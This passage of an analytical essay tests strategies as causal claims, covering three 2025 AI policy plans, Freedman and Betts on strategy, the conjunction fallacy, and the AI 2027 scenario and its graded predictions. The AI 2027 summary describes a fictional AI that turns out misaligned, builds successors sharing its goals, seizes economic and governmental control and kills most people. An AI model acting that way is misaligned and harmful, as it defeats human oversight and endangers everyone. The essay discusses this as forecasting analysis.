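The hallmarks depend much less on these cases, because a statement that would be equally true of every bank is untestable whether or not the bank that wrote it later prospers.

### Three plans for AI

Rumelt's kernel gives a way to compare three conflicting AI proposals from 2025. The first, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), proposes that states deter one another from seizing control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* set out the Trump administration's programme for winning the AI race. Later that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence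 Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, proposed a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| | Win the race | Deter a bid for dominance | Halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Countries are competing for leadership in AI, and red tape and slow construction hold American companies back | A state may try to gain sole control of superintelligence, which would threaten all the others | Superintelligence that comes too early could cause human extinction, instability between states or misuse |
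| Guiding policy | Build the largest AI industry and lead the world with it | Make any such attempt futile | Stop dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, and keep today's safe uses |
| Main actions | Cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres, export American AI | Threaten sabotage, keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, strengthen the economy and armed forces with AI | The United States and China lead a coalition that limits training, bans dangerous research and checks compliance |

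No government could follow all three, because limits on training would hold back the industry that the White House wants to enlarge. If Scher and colleagues' diagnosis is right, an American victory in the race could also be as dangerous as a Chinese one. The kernel makes the conflict easy to see but doesn't show which diagnosis is correct.

The White House states its causal claim openly. According to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This makes a chain:

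fewer obstacles → largest ecosystem → American standards → economic and security benefits

Rumelt's warning about long lists applies here. The news site ExecutiveGov reported more than ninety federal policy actions, and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a 23-page document that "casts a wide net". Michael Kratsios, one of the plan's authors, said that it galvanised federal efforts. That is a reasonable defence, since a plan for a whole government has to give many agencies something to do. Many of the actions support one another. For example, faster permits for data centres help companies build better systems to export. However, an executive order issued the same day against "woke" AI in the federal government has no obvious place in the chain.

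The weakest step is from having the largest industry to setting the standards. A country may have the largest industry because foreign customers already prefer its technology, in which case making the industry bigger would not make them prefer it. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the plan as applying mainly to government, but this step depends on what foreign buyers choose. The White House could answer that size attracts customers by itself, as it did in personal computers. In the late 1990s Rumelt told Steve Jobs that Apple could not overcome the dominance of Windows and Intel. Jobs said he would wait for the next big thing, and Apple grew through the iPod and the iPhone instead, so the PC standard lasted but did not give Microsoft and Intel the next market.

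Winning is also hard to define. If every country keeps building, the race has no obvious end, and an administration can say in any year that it is ahead or that the race is still on.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers because sabotage is relatively easy.

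Their comparison with nuclear weapons hides a difference in what the offender stands to lose. A nuclear attacker risks its own cities, while a state whose AI project fails may lose little more than the project. Let *p* be the chance that the project succeeds before anyone stops it, *G* the gain from dominance and *L* the loss from sabotage. If the state cares only about the average result, the attempt is worth making when

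*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If dominance is worth nineteen times as much as the loss, a bid for it is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 5 per cent. Deterrence can then work only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed or the offender would lose much more than a data centre.

So the case for deterrence depends mostly on the claim that sabotage is easy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The paper calls deterrence a promising strategy overall, because both sides would slow down, but finds it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a delay is valuable even if it is temporary, and that a threat of escalation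 is part of what makes any deterrent work.

They would find it harder to say what counts as an aggressive bid. Four months after they wrote that MAIM already described the situation, the White House was presenting AI as a race for "global dominance". If this was the kind of bid they meant, the fear of sabotage had not prevented it. If it was ordinary economic competition, which they encourage, rival governments need a way to tell the two apart before attacking anything.

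The halt that Scher and colleagues propose has the most coherent actions of the three. They expect little trust between the parties, so they make verification central. They would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. Research would probably be harder to police than training, because the largest training runs need big data centres that inspectors can look for, while a few people can work on an idea almost anywhere.

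The weakest step is the first, in which the United States and China have to agree to lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. In Rumelt's terms, they may have found the most important obstacle but not one that anybody can remove, and getting the agreement signed looks about as hard as the problem it is meant to solve. They answer that they hope the draft will give direction to research and policy.

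They could make the stronger reply that the two governments may be unwilling partly because neither could tell whether the other was cheating, and that researchers can work on verification now. If so, better verification is the crux. It would count against this claim if inspectors had a reliable way to check compliance and both governments still showed no interest, because distrust was then probably not what held them back.

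## Freedman: strategy as a story about the future

Rumelt wants strategists to start from a problem instead of a goal. Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies at King's College London, agrees, but he pays more attention to how other people respond to the opening move. His *Strategy: A History* (2013) runs from chimpanzees and the Bible through war, revolution and business to modern social science. It closes by arguing that a strategy is a kind of story "told in the future tense" (quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Society).

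### Plans, narratives and scripts

In *Strategy* (2013), a Carnegie Council talk about his book, Freedman defined a plan as a sequence of events that leads to a desired outcome, with each move building on the one before. Engineers can often work this way, but strategists deal with people who have wills of their own, and even colleagues and subordinates may not do what the plan needs. *The Lion versus the Fox*, Hurst's review of the book, quotes its conclusion that the only move anyone can anticipate with much certainty is the first one made by the player following the strategy.

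Freedman turned to stories because people think in them, so a strategist who wants others to act needs a story they can follow. He also distrusts stories, because people tend to put themselves at the centre and play down the impersonal forces that also shaped the outcome. Hurst adds that accounts of corporate success likewise exaggerate what individuals did and how deliberately they did it.

He therefore prefers the idea of a script. Cognitive psychologists use the word for the sequence of events people expect in a familiar situation, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. A narrative gives events a meaning and usually an ending. Allio (2014), in *So many nostrums, but no certain strategic elixir*, describes a script as giving each character a role and encouraging them all to act so that the story comes true. A script also allows improvisation, which Hurst considers its main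 advantage. For example, a diner who learns that the fish has run out can order something else.

Churchill's strategy in 1940, which Freedman admires, fits this description. Churchill could not yet aim at victory, so he aimed to ensure Britain's survival and bring the United States into the war, and he cultivated President Roosevelt from the start. When Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, Churchill put aside his old hostility to Bolshevism and welcomed the Soviets as allies. His script included American entry but left open how and when it would happen. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, an event outside his control, finally brought the Americans fully into the war.

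This freedom makes a strategy harder to test. If Churchill could have revised every part of his script, no event could have shown that he was wrong. But he could not have revised his beliefs that Britain needed powerful allies to win and that it could hold out until they came, and evidence could count against either. Testing a script therefore requires finding the parts its author is unwilling to rewrite.

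Improvising does not replace thinking ahead. Hoffman faulted the planners of the Iraq war for having no real theory of how victory would lead to a stable government. Freedman, who sat on Britain's official inquiry into the war, thinks they did have one. They expected Iraqis to be happy, an administration to be in place and the Iraqi army to be more or less intact, so American troops could leave quickly. Some people knew why this might go wrong, but the planners ignored them. When these expectations proved wrong, the Americans had to improvise without preparation and, in Freedman's view, never caught up.

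He also compares strategy to a soap opera, because a strategist, unlike a dramatist, cannot end the story. A general who wins a battle may have to fight another, and a party that wins an election has to govern.

### Creating power without a master strategist

Freedman defines strategy as "the art of creating power". He explains in *The art of creating power* (Prospect, 2013) that a good strategy gets a better result than anyone would have expected from the starting resources.

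This is a comparison with a forecast, so it works only if somebody makes the forecast beforehand. Otherwise people can explain any surprising victory by saying that the winner had been stronger than he looked. Luck can produce the same surprise. Freedman points out that David needed the stone to knock Goliath out and the Philistines to accept the result, and that the trick could work only once. He thinks the weak usually do better by finding allies than by being clever, and he notes that a chimpanzee who challenges the dominant male often brings a partner.

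Freedman thought that strategies usually come from leaders who have little time, poor information and no way of foreseeing the indirect effects of what they do. He devoted a chapter to "the myth of the master strategist", criticising Colin Gray and Harry Yarger, who wanted strategists to grasp a conflict as a whole and steer all its effects. The Reviews in History review of *Strategy* quotes Gray as placing the job above more than 99.9 per cent of the personnel in any army.

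Daniel Steed, a lecturer at the University of Exeter, objected in *Finding Strategic Man*, published in War on the Rocks. He read Freedman as claiming that no such strategist can exist, which a single example would refute. His example was Alexander the Great, who mastered every kind of warfare known in his time and kept conquered peoples quiet by respecting their religions and local government. For modern cases Steed lowered the standard to "good enough" and named Eisenhower, Thatcher, Reagan and Petraeus. He also argued that Freedman saw the matter from a liberal-democratic viewpoint, since democracies deliberately keep generals away from political power and other systems may not.

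Freedman answered in *The Master Strategist is Still a Myth* (Freedman, 2014). He pointed out that Thatcher had not expected Argentina to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982. She sent a task force after the head of the navy told her he could get one to sea quickly, and at first she meant it to support negotiations. At one point she accepted that Britain might not be able to restore its administration of the islands. Freedman wrote that if Argentina's diplomacy and military planning had been better, people might now remember a humiliating failure. Alexander's career lasted barely thirteen years and his successors did not sustain what he achieved, so nobody knows how his reputation would have fared had he lived longer. Churchill would have been remembered as a brilliant failure if he had died in the 1930s.

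Freedman's argument is stronger than Steed's, because Steed picks his strategists by their victories and then treats those victories as proof of their skill. Freedman's position is also hard to test. He recommends diagnosis, empathy, coalitions and a readiness to change course, but accepts that a real situation may suit someone stubborn, autocratic and narrowly focused. If almost any temperament can turn out to be the right one, a leader's success or failure is little evidence for or against Freedman's advice.

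### How a false story can succeed

A strategy's success depends on people's opinions much more than a drug's does. Apart from placebo effects, what a patient thinks of a drug makes no difference to whether it lowers blood pressure. Wood (2019), a thesis on strategy and communication, quotes Freedman's view that strategy is "always about persuasion", whether of possible partners or of adversaries.

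Suppose ten governments are considering joint sanctions, and each will join only if it expects at least six others to join. If they all believe the coalition will form, all ten join, and if none believes it, none joins. Their interests and economies are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which story they believe. Someone who announces that the coalition will form is making a prediction and also helping to make it come true.

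A strategy can succeed even when its story is false. France's nuclear threat could have deterred Moscow as long as Soviet leaders believed it, even if no French president would ever have ordered a strike. The Strategy Bridge's *Strategy as Fiction* describes strategy in general as convincing an adversary that a certain future is likely.

Believing a strategic story can make only some of its claims true, though. Ten governments can persuade one another to impose sanctions, but persuasion alone cannot shrink the target's economy. An analyst should therefore separate these two kinds of claim before testing the story. For the claim that a coalition will form, the useful evidence is whether governments changed their minds after hearing the story, and whether they were going to join anyway. The claim about the economy can be wrong however many people believe it, and trade figures can show that.

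### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Stories persuade partly through detail, and every added detail makes a story less likely to be true as a whole. If *A* and *B* are two events, then

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which *A* happens.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how readily people break this rule. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named this the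 conjunction fallacy and attributed it to people judging how well a description fits Linda and reporting that as a probability.

Another of their experiments, from 1982, bears directly on strategy. They questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland that year. The average (geometric mean) estimate was 0.47 per cent for this longer story, more than three times the 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

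The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. But the experiment does not show which group's estimate was less accurate. People who saw only the suspension may have estimated too low because they forgot about Poland. A detailed scenario can help by reminding people of a way to reach an outcome that they had missed. People go wrong when they judge the whole scenario more likely than its ending.

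The wording of a question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure than the first. When they asked how many men out of a hundred fell into each group, only about 25 per cent made this mistake. Someone reading a scenario can likewise imagine a hundred possible futures and ask how many contain every event in the story.

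### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author and wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

Lifland summarised the plot of *AI 2027* in a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). AI systems become good at programming and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 China steals the leading system from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the race tightens. AI systems then improve their successors so fast that they go from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from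 the ones they intended. An employee leaks the warnings, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, the AI designs its successors to share its own goals, gradually takes control of the economy and the government, and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company spends a few months moving to a safer kind of system, which turns out to be aligned. The authors thought the race ending more likely. They wrote the other partly to work out what success would involve, and partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident.

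Lifland acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said that specific ones are worth making even when each is improbable. For instance, he recalled that the goals the AI acquires in the story had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

He also described a problem that the conjunction rule does not cover. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave such events out every month, yet the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. The resulting story is unusually quiet, and Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more strange events.

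### Grading the story

Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* had dates and numbers, so people could tell if they were wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their check of the ones for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| What the authors predicted | Their figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
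| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation for that company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over other companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months between the top American companies |

For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the story. Averaged by category, the results came to about 65 per cent of the story's pace. The individual predictions have a higher mean, 75 per cent, and a median of 84. They preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they regarded as less informative than what AI systems can do.

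They then moved the dates. In the story, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which puts the jump between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

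Two of the measures show how much a grade can depend on the baseline. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before AI stops completing it reliably. On this measure, progress ran at 1.04 times the expected pace compared with a typical path from the forecasting model, but at 0.66 times compared with the published curve, which contained an error. The forecast also scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains that the estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025 had been too high, so the gain during the year looked small against the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had reason to grade their own forecast leniently, but they published their workings, so critics can check the calculations.

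They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some had been easy to get right, and they admit that their description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it. One that was hard to judge was their prediction that in 2025 AI systems would no longer misbehave as dramatically as some had in 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. The "MechaHitler" episode was partly the users' doing and partly the AI's, and they could not decide how much it counted against this prediction.

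Later assessments were mixed. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* found that the story had been right that consumers would be slow to adopt AI agents and that programmers would use them heavily. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress from the start, found many of the specific predictions uncomfortably accurate a year later. It also reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had drifted towards its slower forecast during 2025 and moved back early in 2026. A reply on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, noted that revenue had since risen further above what the story predicted. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to 2030, with about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2027, and that he and Kokotajlo might both shorten their forecasts again.

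Other critics rejected the story itself. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as fiction. That alone doesn't settle much, since the authors deliberately chose to write fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made an objection that can be tested. He expected real-world inertia to delay any complete change in society, even as AI improved. Consumers' slow uptake of agents supports his view, though the revenue figures are some evidence against it.

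### What the grade leaves out

The 65 per cent measures the pace of events. It says very little about what anyone should do, and a reader who finds the early chapters accurate may come to trust the ending more than the evidence allows. The advice hidden in the two endings is a causal claim, that slowing down makes a good outcome likelier:

P(good outcome | slow down) > P(good outcome | race on)

No benchmark score or revenue figure from 2025 bears on this directly. The world will take only one of the two paths, so nobody will be able to compare them. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* at the forum LessWrong made a related complaint, that the authors could grade claims about capability and revenue but not claims about alignment, at least until something went visibly wrong.

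The prediction about the size of the leading company's lead does matter to the advice, though you can't see this from the overall figure. In the slowdown ending, a company uses a lead of a few months to make its AI safe. If the leading American companies are no more than two months apart, a company that pauses for three months loses its lead unless its rivals pause too. An error about the size of the lead therefore makes that ending less plausible than an error about a programming test would, whatever weight each has in the average.

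Lifland and his co-authors had a low opinion of the slowdown ending as a plan. He told Filan that they had tried to write a version that would still end well if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, and could not find one that seemed realistic. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) later turned this experience into a method. It argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Writing such a story is a good way to find a missing link but a poor way to confirm that the links hold, because a skilled writer can make a weak link seem plausible by adding detail, as the Istanbul forecasters' estimates for Poland showed.

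The AI Futures Project published its own recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Before it appeared, Filan suggested to Lifland that the slowdown ending had forecast what governments would do and been hopeful about alignment, while the new story would be hopeful about governments and forecast progress on alignment. Lifland thought this was a good way to put it.

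A recommendation does not have to be probable, but it does need people who could carry it out. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that the story seems to depend, without saying so, on political leaders adopting the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China by 2028. The reader also thought the story overlooks the possibility that a worried government might take over the AI companies. Both points concern events observable within a few years. If 2028 passes and neither government treats superintelligence as urgent, the story will need a different opening, but nobody will have learned whether a delay until 2040 would have made the world safer.

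## The case that strategy cannot control outcomes

Freedman thought a strategist could foresee little beyond the opening move. Some sceptics go further and deny that effective strategy exists, because they think war is too complex and uncertain for anyone to connect an act of force to a political result. If they are right, there is little point in testing a strategy as a causal claim, because every such claim would be a guess.

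Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, defined strategy in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000) as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends". He set out ten critiques of the belief that such plans work and answered each one. The critiques concern foresight and hindsight, psychology, organisations, and politics.

### Luck or genius

The first critique is that nobody can tell beforehand which risks are reasonable, so what people call strategic genius is only luck. Observers miss this because they already know how each gamble turned out.

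Betts compared Churchill's decision to fight on in 1940 with Hitler's decision to invade the Soviet Union in 1941. In late May 1940 France was collapsing, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out what peace terms Britain could get through Italy, and Churchill had no promise that the United States would ever join the war. When Hitler invaded in June 1941, Germany had beaten Russia in the previous war, the Red Army had recently struggled against Finland, and many British and American officers expected the Soviets to collapse within months. Given what people knew at the time, Hitler's gamble arguably had the better odds, even though Churchill's decision now looks like genius and Hitler's like madness.

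Douglas MacArthur's command in the Korean War shows a similar contrast. In September 1950 he landed troops at Inchon, a port far behind the North Korean front, where extreme tides left only a few hours a day for landing craft. Other senior commanders thought it too risky, but it worked, and the North Korean army fell apart within weeks. MacArthur was equally bold when he then pushed north towards the Yalu River, the border with China. He discounted the danger that China would intervene, and Chinese armies drove his forces back south of Seoul.

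Betts replied that all strategists gamble, and that observers can judge a gamble by the odds and stakes that the gambler could have known. (Psychologists call the habit of judging a decision by its result outcome bias.) For Churchill, let *W* be the value of victory, *D* the value of defeat and *S* the value of a settlement with Hitler. Fighting on with a chance *p* of victory was the better choice if

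*pW* + (1 − *p*)*D* > *S*, or *p* > (*S* − *D*) / (*W* − *D*)

If victory is worth 100, defeat 0 and a settlement 20, Britain should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. Churchill thought a settlement would leave Britain at Germany's mercy, which made it little better than defeat and even a small chance of victory worth taking. Halifax had more hope of tolerable terms, so the two men could have agreed about the odds and still disagreed about whether to fight.

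The same reasoning helps distinguish the Inchon landing from the march to the Yalu. If the landing had failed, many troops would have died, but the army's defensive front in the south would probably have held. When MacArthur marched to the Yalu, he had already rescued South Korea, and he risked war with China to gain the North.

Even a reasonable gamble that pays off may do little to support the theory behind it. The historian David Reynolds described Britain's choice to fight on in 1940 as "right policy, wrong reasons". Churchill and his advisers believed that Germany's economy was overstretched and hoped that blockade and bombing would break it. They also hoped that the Americans would soon enter the war. Germany's economy did not break, the Americans took another year and a half to enter, and the Soviet Union, which British planners had not counted on, did most of the fighting against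 the German army.

### Randomness and prediction

The second critique is that results do not follow plans, because too many causes are at work for a strategist to control. Betts drew here on Leo Tolstoy, chaos theory and his Columbia colleague Robert Jervis.

In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy describes Napoleon issuing detailed orders at the battle of Borodino in 1812 and says the troops carried out none of them, because conditions had changed by the time each order arrived. He compares Napoleon to a child who holds the straps inside a carriage and thinks he is driving it.

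Chaos theory offers a mathematical reason to expect this. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows roughly exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, days. If war behaves this way, even much better intelligence will not let a general see much further ahead.

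Jervis's *System Effects* (1997) explains how actions go astray when many parties are connected. An action aimed at one state changes how others behave, and their reactions affect the state that acted. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Grand Strategy* (Brands, 2012) describes how this happened to Germany before and during the First World War. Germany built battleships to become a leading sea power, which ensured the hostility of Britain, a rival it could not hope to outspend. In 1917 it tried to starve Britain with unrestricted submarine warfare, which brought the United States into the war.

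Betts accepted that war often behaves like this but denied that it always does. A forecaster cannot say whether it will rain in Berlin on a particular day next March, but can usually say whether it will rain tomorrow, and knows that January will be colder than July. Germany's submarine campaign also supports his answer, because part of what happened was predictable even though the plan failed in a complex system. Brands considers American entry virtually certain once the campaign began, and the German leaders had expected it. They went ahead because Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, forecast that Britain would have to make peace in about five months. Britain was still at war that autumn, so the forecast was false.

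### Psychology, organisations and politics

The other eight critiques concern the people and institutions that have to choose a strategy and carry it out.

| Group | The critique | Why strategy can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Leaders fight for unconscious motives and make up political reasons | Such motives are hard to prove, and leaders still have to persuade colleagues |
| Psychology | No mind can weigh everything that matters in a war | Some choices depend on only a few things, and experience helps |
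| Psychology | Enemies from another culture misread threats and signals | A plan can rely on destroying an enemy's forces instead of changing its mind |
| Organisations | Delays and accidents (friction) upset finely timed pressure | Friction also hurts the enemy, and a simple plan leaves room for it |
| Organisations | Routines become ends in themselves (goal displacement) | Leaders can intervene in the few routines that matter most |
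| Organisations | The enemy adapts, and the fighting changes each side's aims | The strategist can adapt too |
| Politics | Democracies change leaders and priorities too often to stay on course | Open debate exposes mistakes, and containment outlasted eight presidents |
| Politics | Politicians choose a compromise between using great force and using none | Compromise is fatal only where half the effort achieves nothing |

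Clausewitz gave the standard warning about compromise, that nobody who wanted to cross a wide ditch would begin by jumping halfway.

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, a review essay that borrows Betts's title, Walling (2015) agrees that the ten critiques are partial and do not show strategy to be impossible. He adds that together they left Betts expecting that whatever can go wrong often will. Any one of these problems may be manageable, but a government at war usually faces several at once.

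### Muddling through and emergent strategy

Perhaps governments could avoid the problem by planning less. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators cannot list all their values, compare every option and pick the best. Instead, he said, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, take a small step and see what happens. This needs much less foresight, since each step rests on a claim about near-term effects that experience can soon correct.

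It works best when officials can reverse their steps and when small steps have small effects. Vietnam shows what can happen otherwise. Betts and Leslie Gelb argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that successive presidents did roughly what they thought necessary to avoid losing. Each increase looked modest, but by 1968 the United States had half a million troops there and no convincing account of how they would win.

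The management scholar Henry Mintzberg found something similar in companies. He called a strategy deliberate when people carry out what they intended, and emergent when their actions form a consistent pattern that no one intended. Recordati quotes him as saying that strategy formation "walks on two feet" and that real strategies fall on a continuum between deliberate and emergent.

Honda's arrival in the American motorcycle market became the standard example. A consulting report had described it as a planned attack based on low costs. Honda's managers later told the business scholar Richard Pascale that they had meant to sell large motorcycles, but these broke down on long American roads. People kept asking about the small bikes the staff rode on errands, so the company sold those.

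Honda's managers could still turn the pattern into a testable claim. Once they saw who was asking about the small bikes, they could predict that people who had never ridden a motorcycle would buy them, and test the prediction by offering the bikes in more shops. But a strategy can emerge this way only if someone is free to act on an unexpected result, and armies at war often lack that freedom.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

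Betts warned that a strategy, like a chain, fails if any link fails. The whole chain is less likely to hold than its weakest link, because the chances multiply, as they did in the sanctions example. If *n* links each hold independently with probability *p*, the whole chain holds with probability *p*ⁿ. Five links at 0.8 give 0.33, and ten links at 0.9 give 0.35.

The same arithmetic applies to government programmes. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, that needed about seventy separate agreements. Even if each agreement independently had a 99 per cent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all seventy would be only about 49 per cent. In *Improbable Implementation* (2008), Alexander calls this a paradox, because these figures make it surprising that any federal programme succeeds. Since some do, either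 the probabilities or the assumption of independence must be wrong. Alexander reports that another scholar, Bowen, relaxed the independence assumption and got better odds.

Multiplying is always correct if each number is the chance that a link holds *given that the earlier ones held*:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*)

People go wrong when they estimate each link separately and then multiply the estimates as if nothing connected the links. Suppose all five links depend on whether the enemy government is as fragile as it looks. There is a 75 per cent chance that it is, and then each link holds with probability 0.95. If it is not, each holds with probability only 0.35. Averaged over the two cases, each link still holds 80 per cent of the time, but the chance that all five hold is

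0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58

The links now tend to succeed or fail together, which is good for a strategy that needs all of them.

A second route to the goal also improves the odds, unless both would fail for the same reason. Here is how the odds change for a strategy whose links each hold 80 per cent of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Five independent links | 33% |
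| Five links that share the cause described above | 58% |
| Five links that always stand or fall together | 80% |
| Two separate chains of five links, either of which is enough | 55% |
| One chain of five, with an independent backup for each link | 82% |

The last two arrangements use the same ten links. Backups at every step do better because one failed link no longer ruins a whole route. A strategist can get some of this benefit by trying again after a refusal, or by settling several agreements in one negotiation so that fewer negotiations can fail.

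The success of one link can also make a later one more likely to fail. Success at Inchon encouraged MacArthur to go north, and his advance brought in the Chinese. In the extreme case, where one of the five links always fails because the others have held, each link can hold 80 per cent of the time and the strategy will still never work. Betts's warning about long chains is therefore a sound starting point, but nobody can work out the odds from the number of links alone.

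### When the odds justify using force

Betts thought that any particular strategy had, at best, a weak chance of being carried out successfully. He still thought that strategy sometimes works. He concluded that plans should be simple, because each extra part is another thing that can go wrong, and that governments should use force only when the stakes are high or the costs are low.

The second lesson is that a government that doubts it will succeed should use force only when the gain would be very large relative to the losses. If force brings losses of *C* whether or not it works, and success is worth *G*, using it makes sense only if *pG* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success. At a 33 per cent chance, the gain must be worth more than three times the losses.

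But applying the rule also requires forecasts. In a later interview with White (2020), in *What Makes Strategy Grand?*, Betts said that costs are very hard to estimate and that leaders often decide "by the seat of the pants". A war may therefore pass his test because leaders underestimated its costs, and then turn out to be ruinous. Leaders can also exaggerate the stakes, and a large enough *G* justifies a war at almost any odds. Betts guarded against this partly by opposing preventive wars, which governments start for fear of what an enemy may do later. According to Walling, Betts thought such wars rarely turn out well.

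Walling observes that Betts comes close to reinventing the Powell Doctrine, the American general Colin Powell's policy of going to war reluctantly but with overwhelming force. Walling doubts that a government can always choose between overwhelming force and none. Some mid-range threats may call for drone strikes or special operations, although he admits these may turn out to be half-measures.

Their disagreement depends partly on whether a problem resembles Clausewitz's ditch. Half the force needed to take a city may achieve nothing, but a raid that kills some of a group's commanders may reduce its attacks even if the group survives. Researchers could test this by comparing a group's attacks before and after such a raid with attacks by similar groups that nobody raided.

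Classics of Strategy's *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, a commentary on the exchange, raises a different objection. Even when armed forces are not fighting, where a country stations and trains them can reassure allies and deter or provoke rivals, so counting only wars misses much of what a military strategy does. These effects are no easier to predict than those of war, as the dispute between restraint and primacy shows.

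### Doubts about grand strategy

In *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts (2021) asked the same question about grand strategy, a state's overall theory of its security. Recordati quotes him as saying that the concept "makes sense abstractly, but falters in application". Betts also accused its defenders of rescuing it by redefining it as a flexible process whenever critics show that governments do not follow a plan.

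Recordati answers that the critics' attack depends on defining grand strategy as a detailed long-term plan. He offers Bismarck as a counterexample, who described his own work as continuous gambling and whose greatest successes came from handling uncertain events well. Recordati is right that strategists have long thought of their work as adaptation. But if every change of course counts as successful adaptation, no outcome can count against the strategy, and the defence becomes a protective reinterpretation, one that explains away failed predictions.

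Brands concedes a lot to the sceptics. He quotes Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, saying that "policy is baloney", and President Bill Clinton telling an adviser that strategic coherence was "largely imposed after the fact". He suspects that these remarks reveal as much about the officials as about grand strategy. His better evidence is his account of the Truman administration, which he finds much messier than the golden age of strategy that many admirers see in it.

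The Marshall Plan of 1947 rested on a short chain:

American aid → economic recovery → political stability → no communist gains in Western Europe

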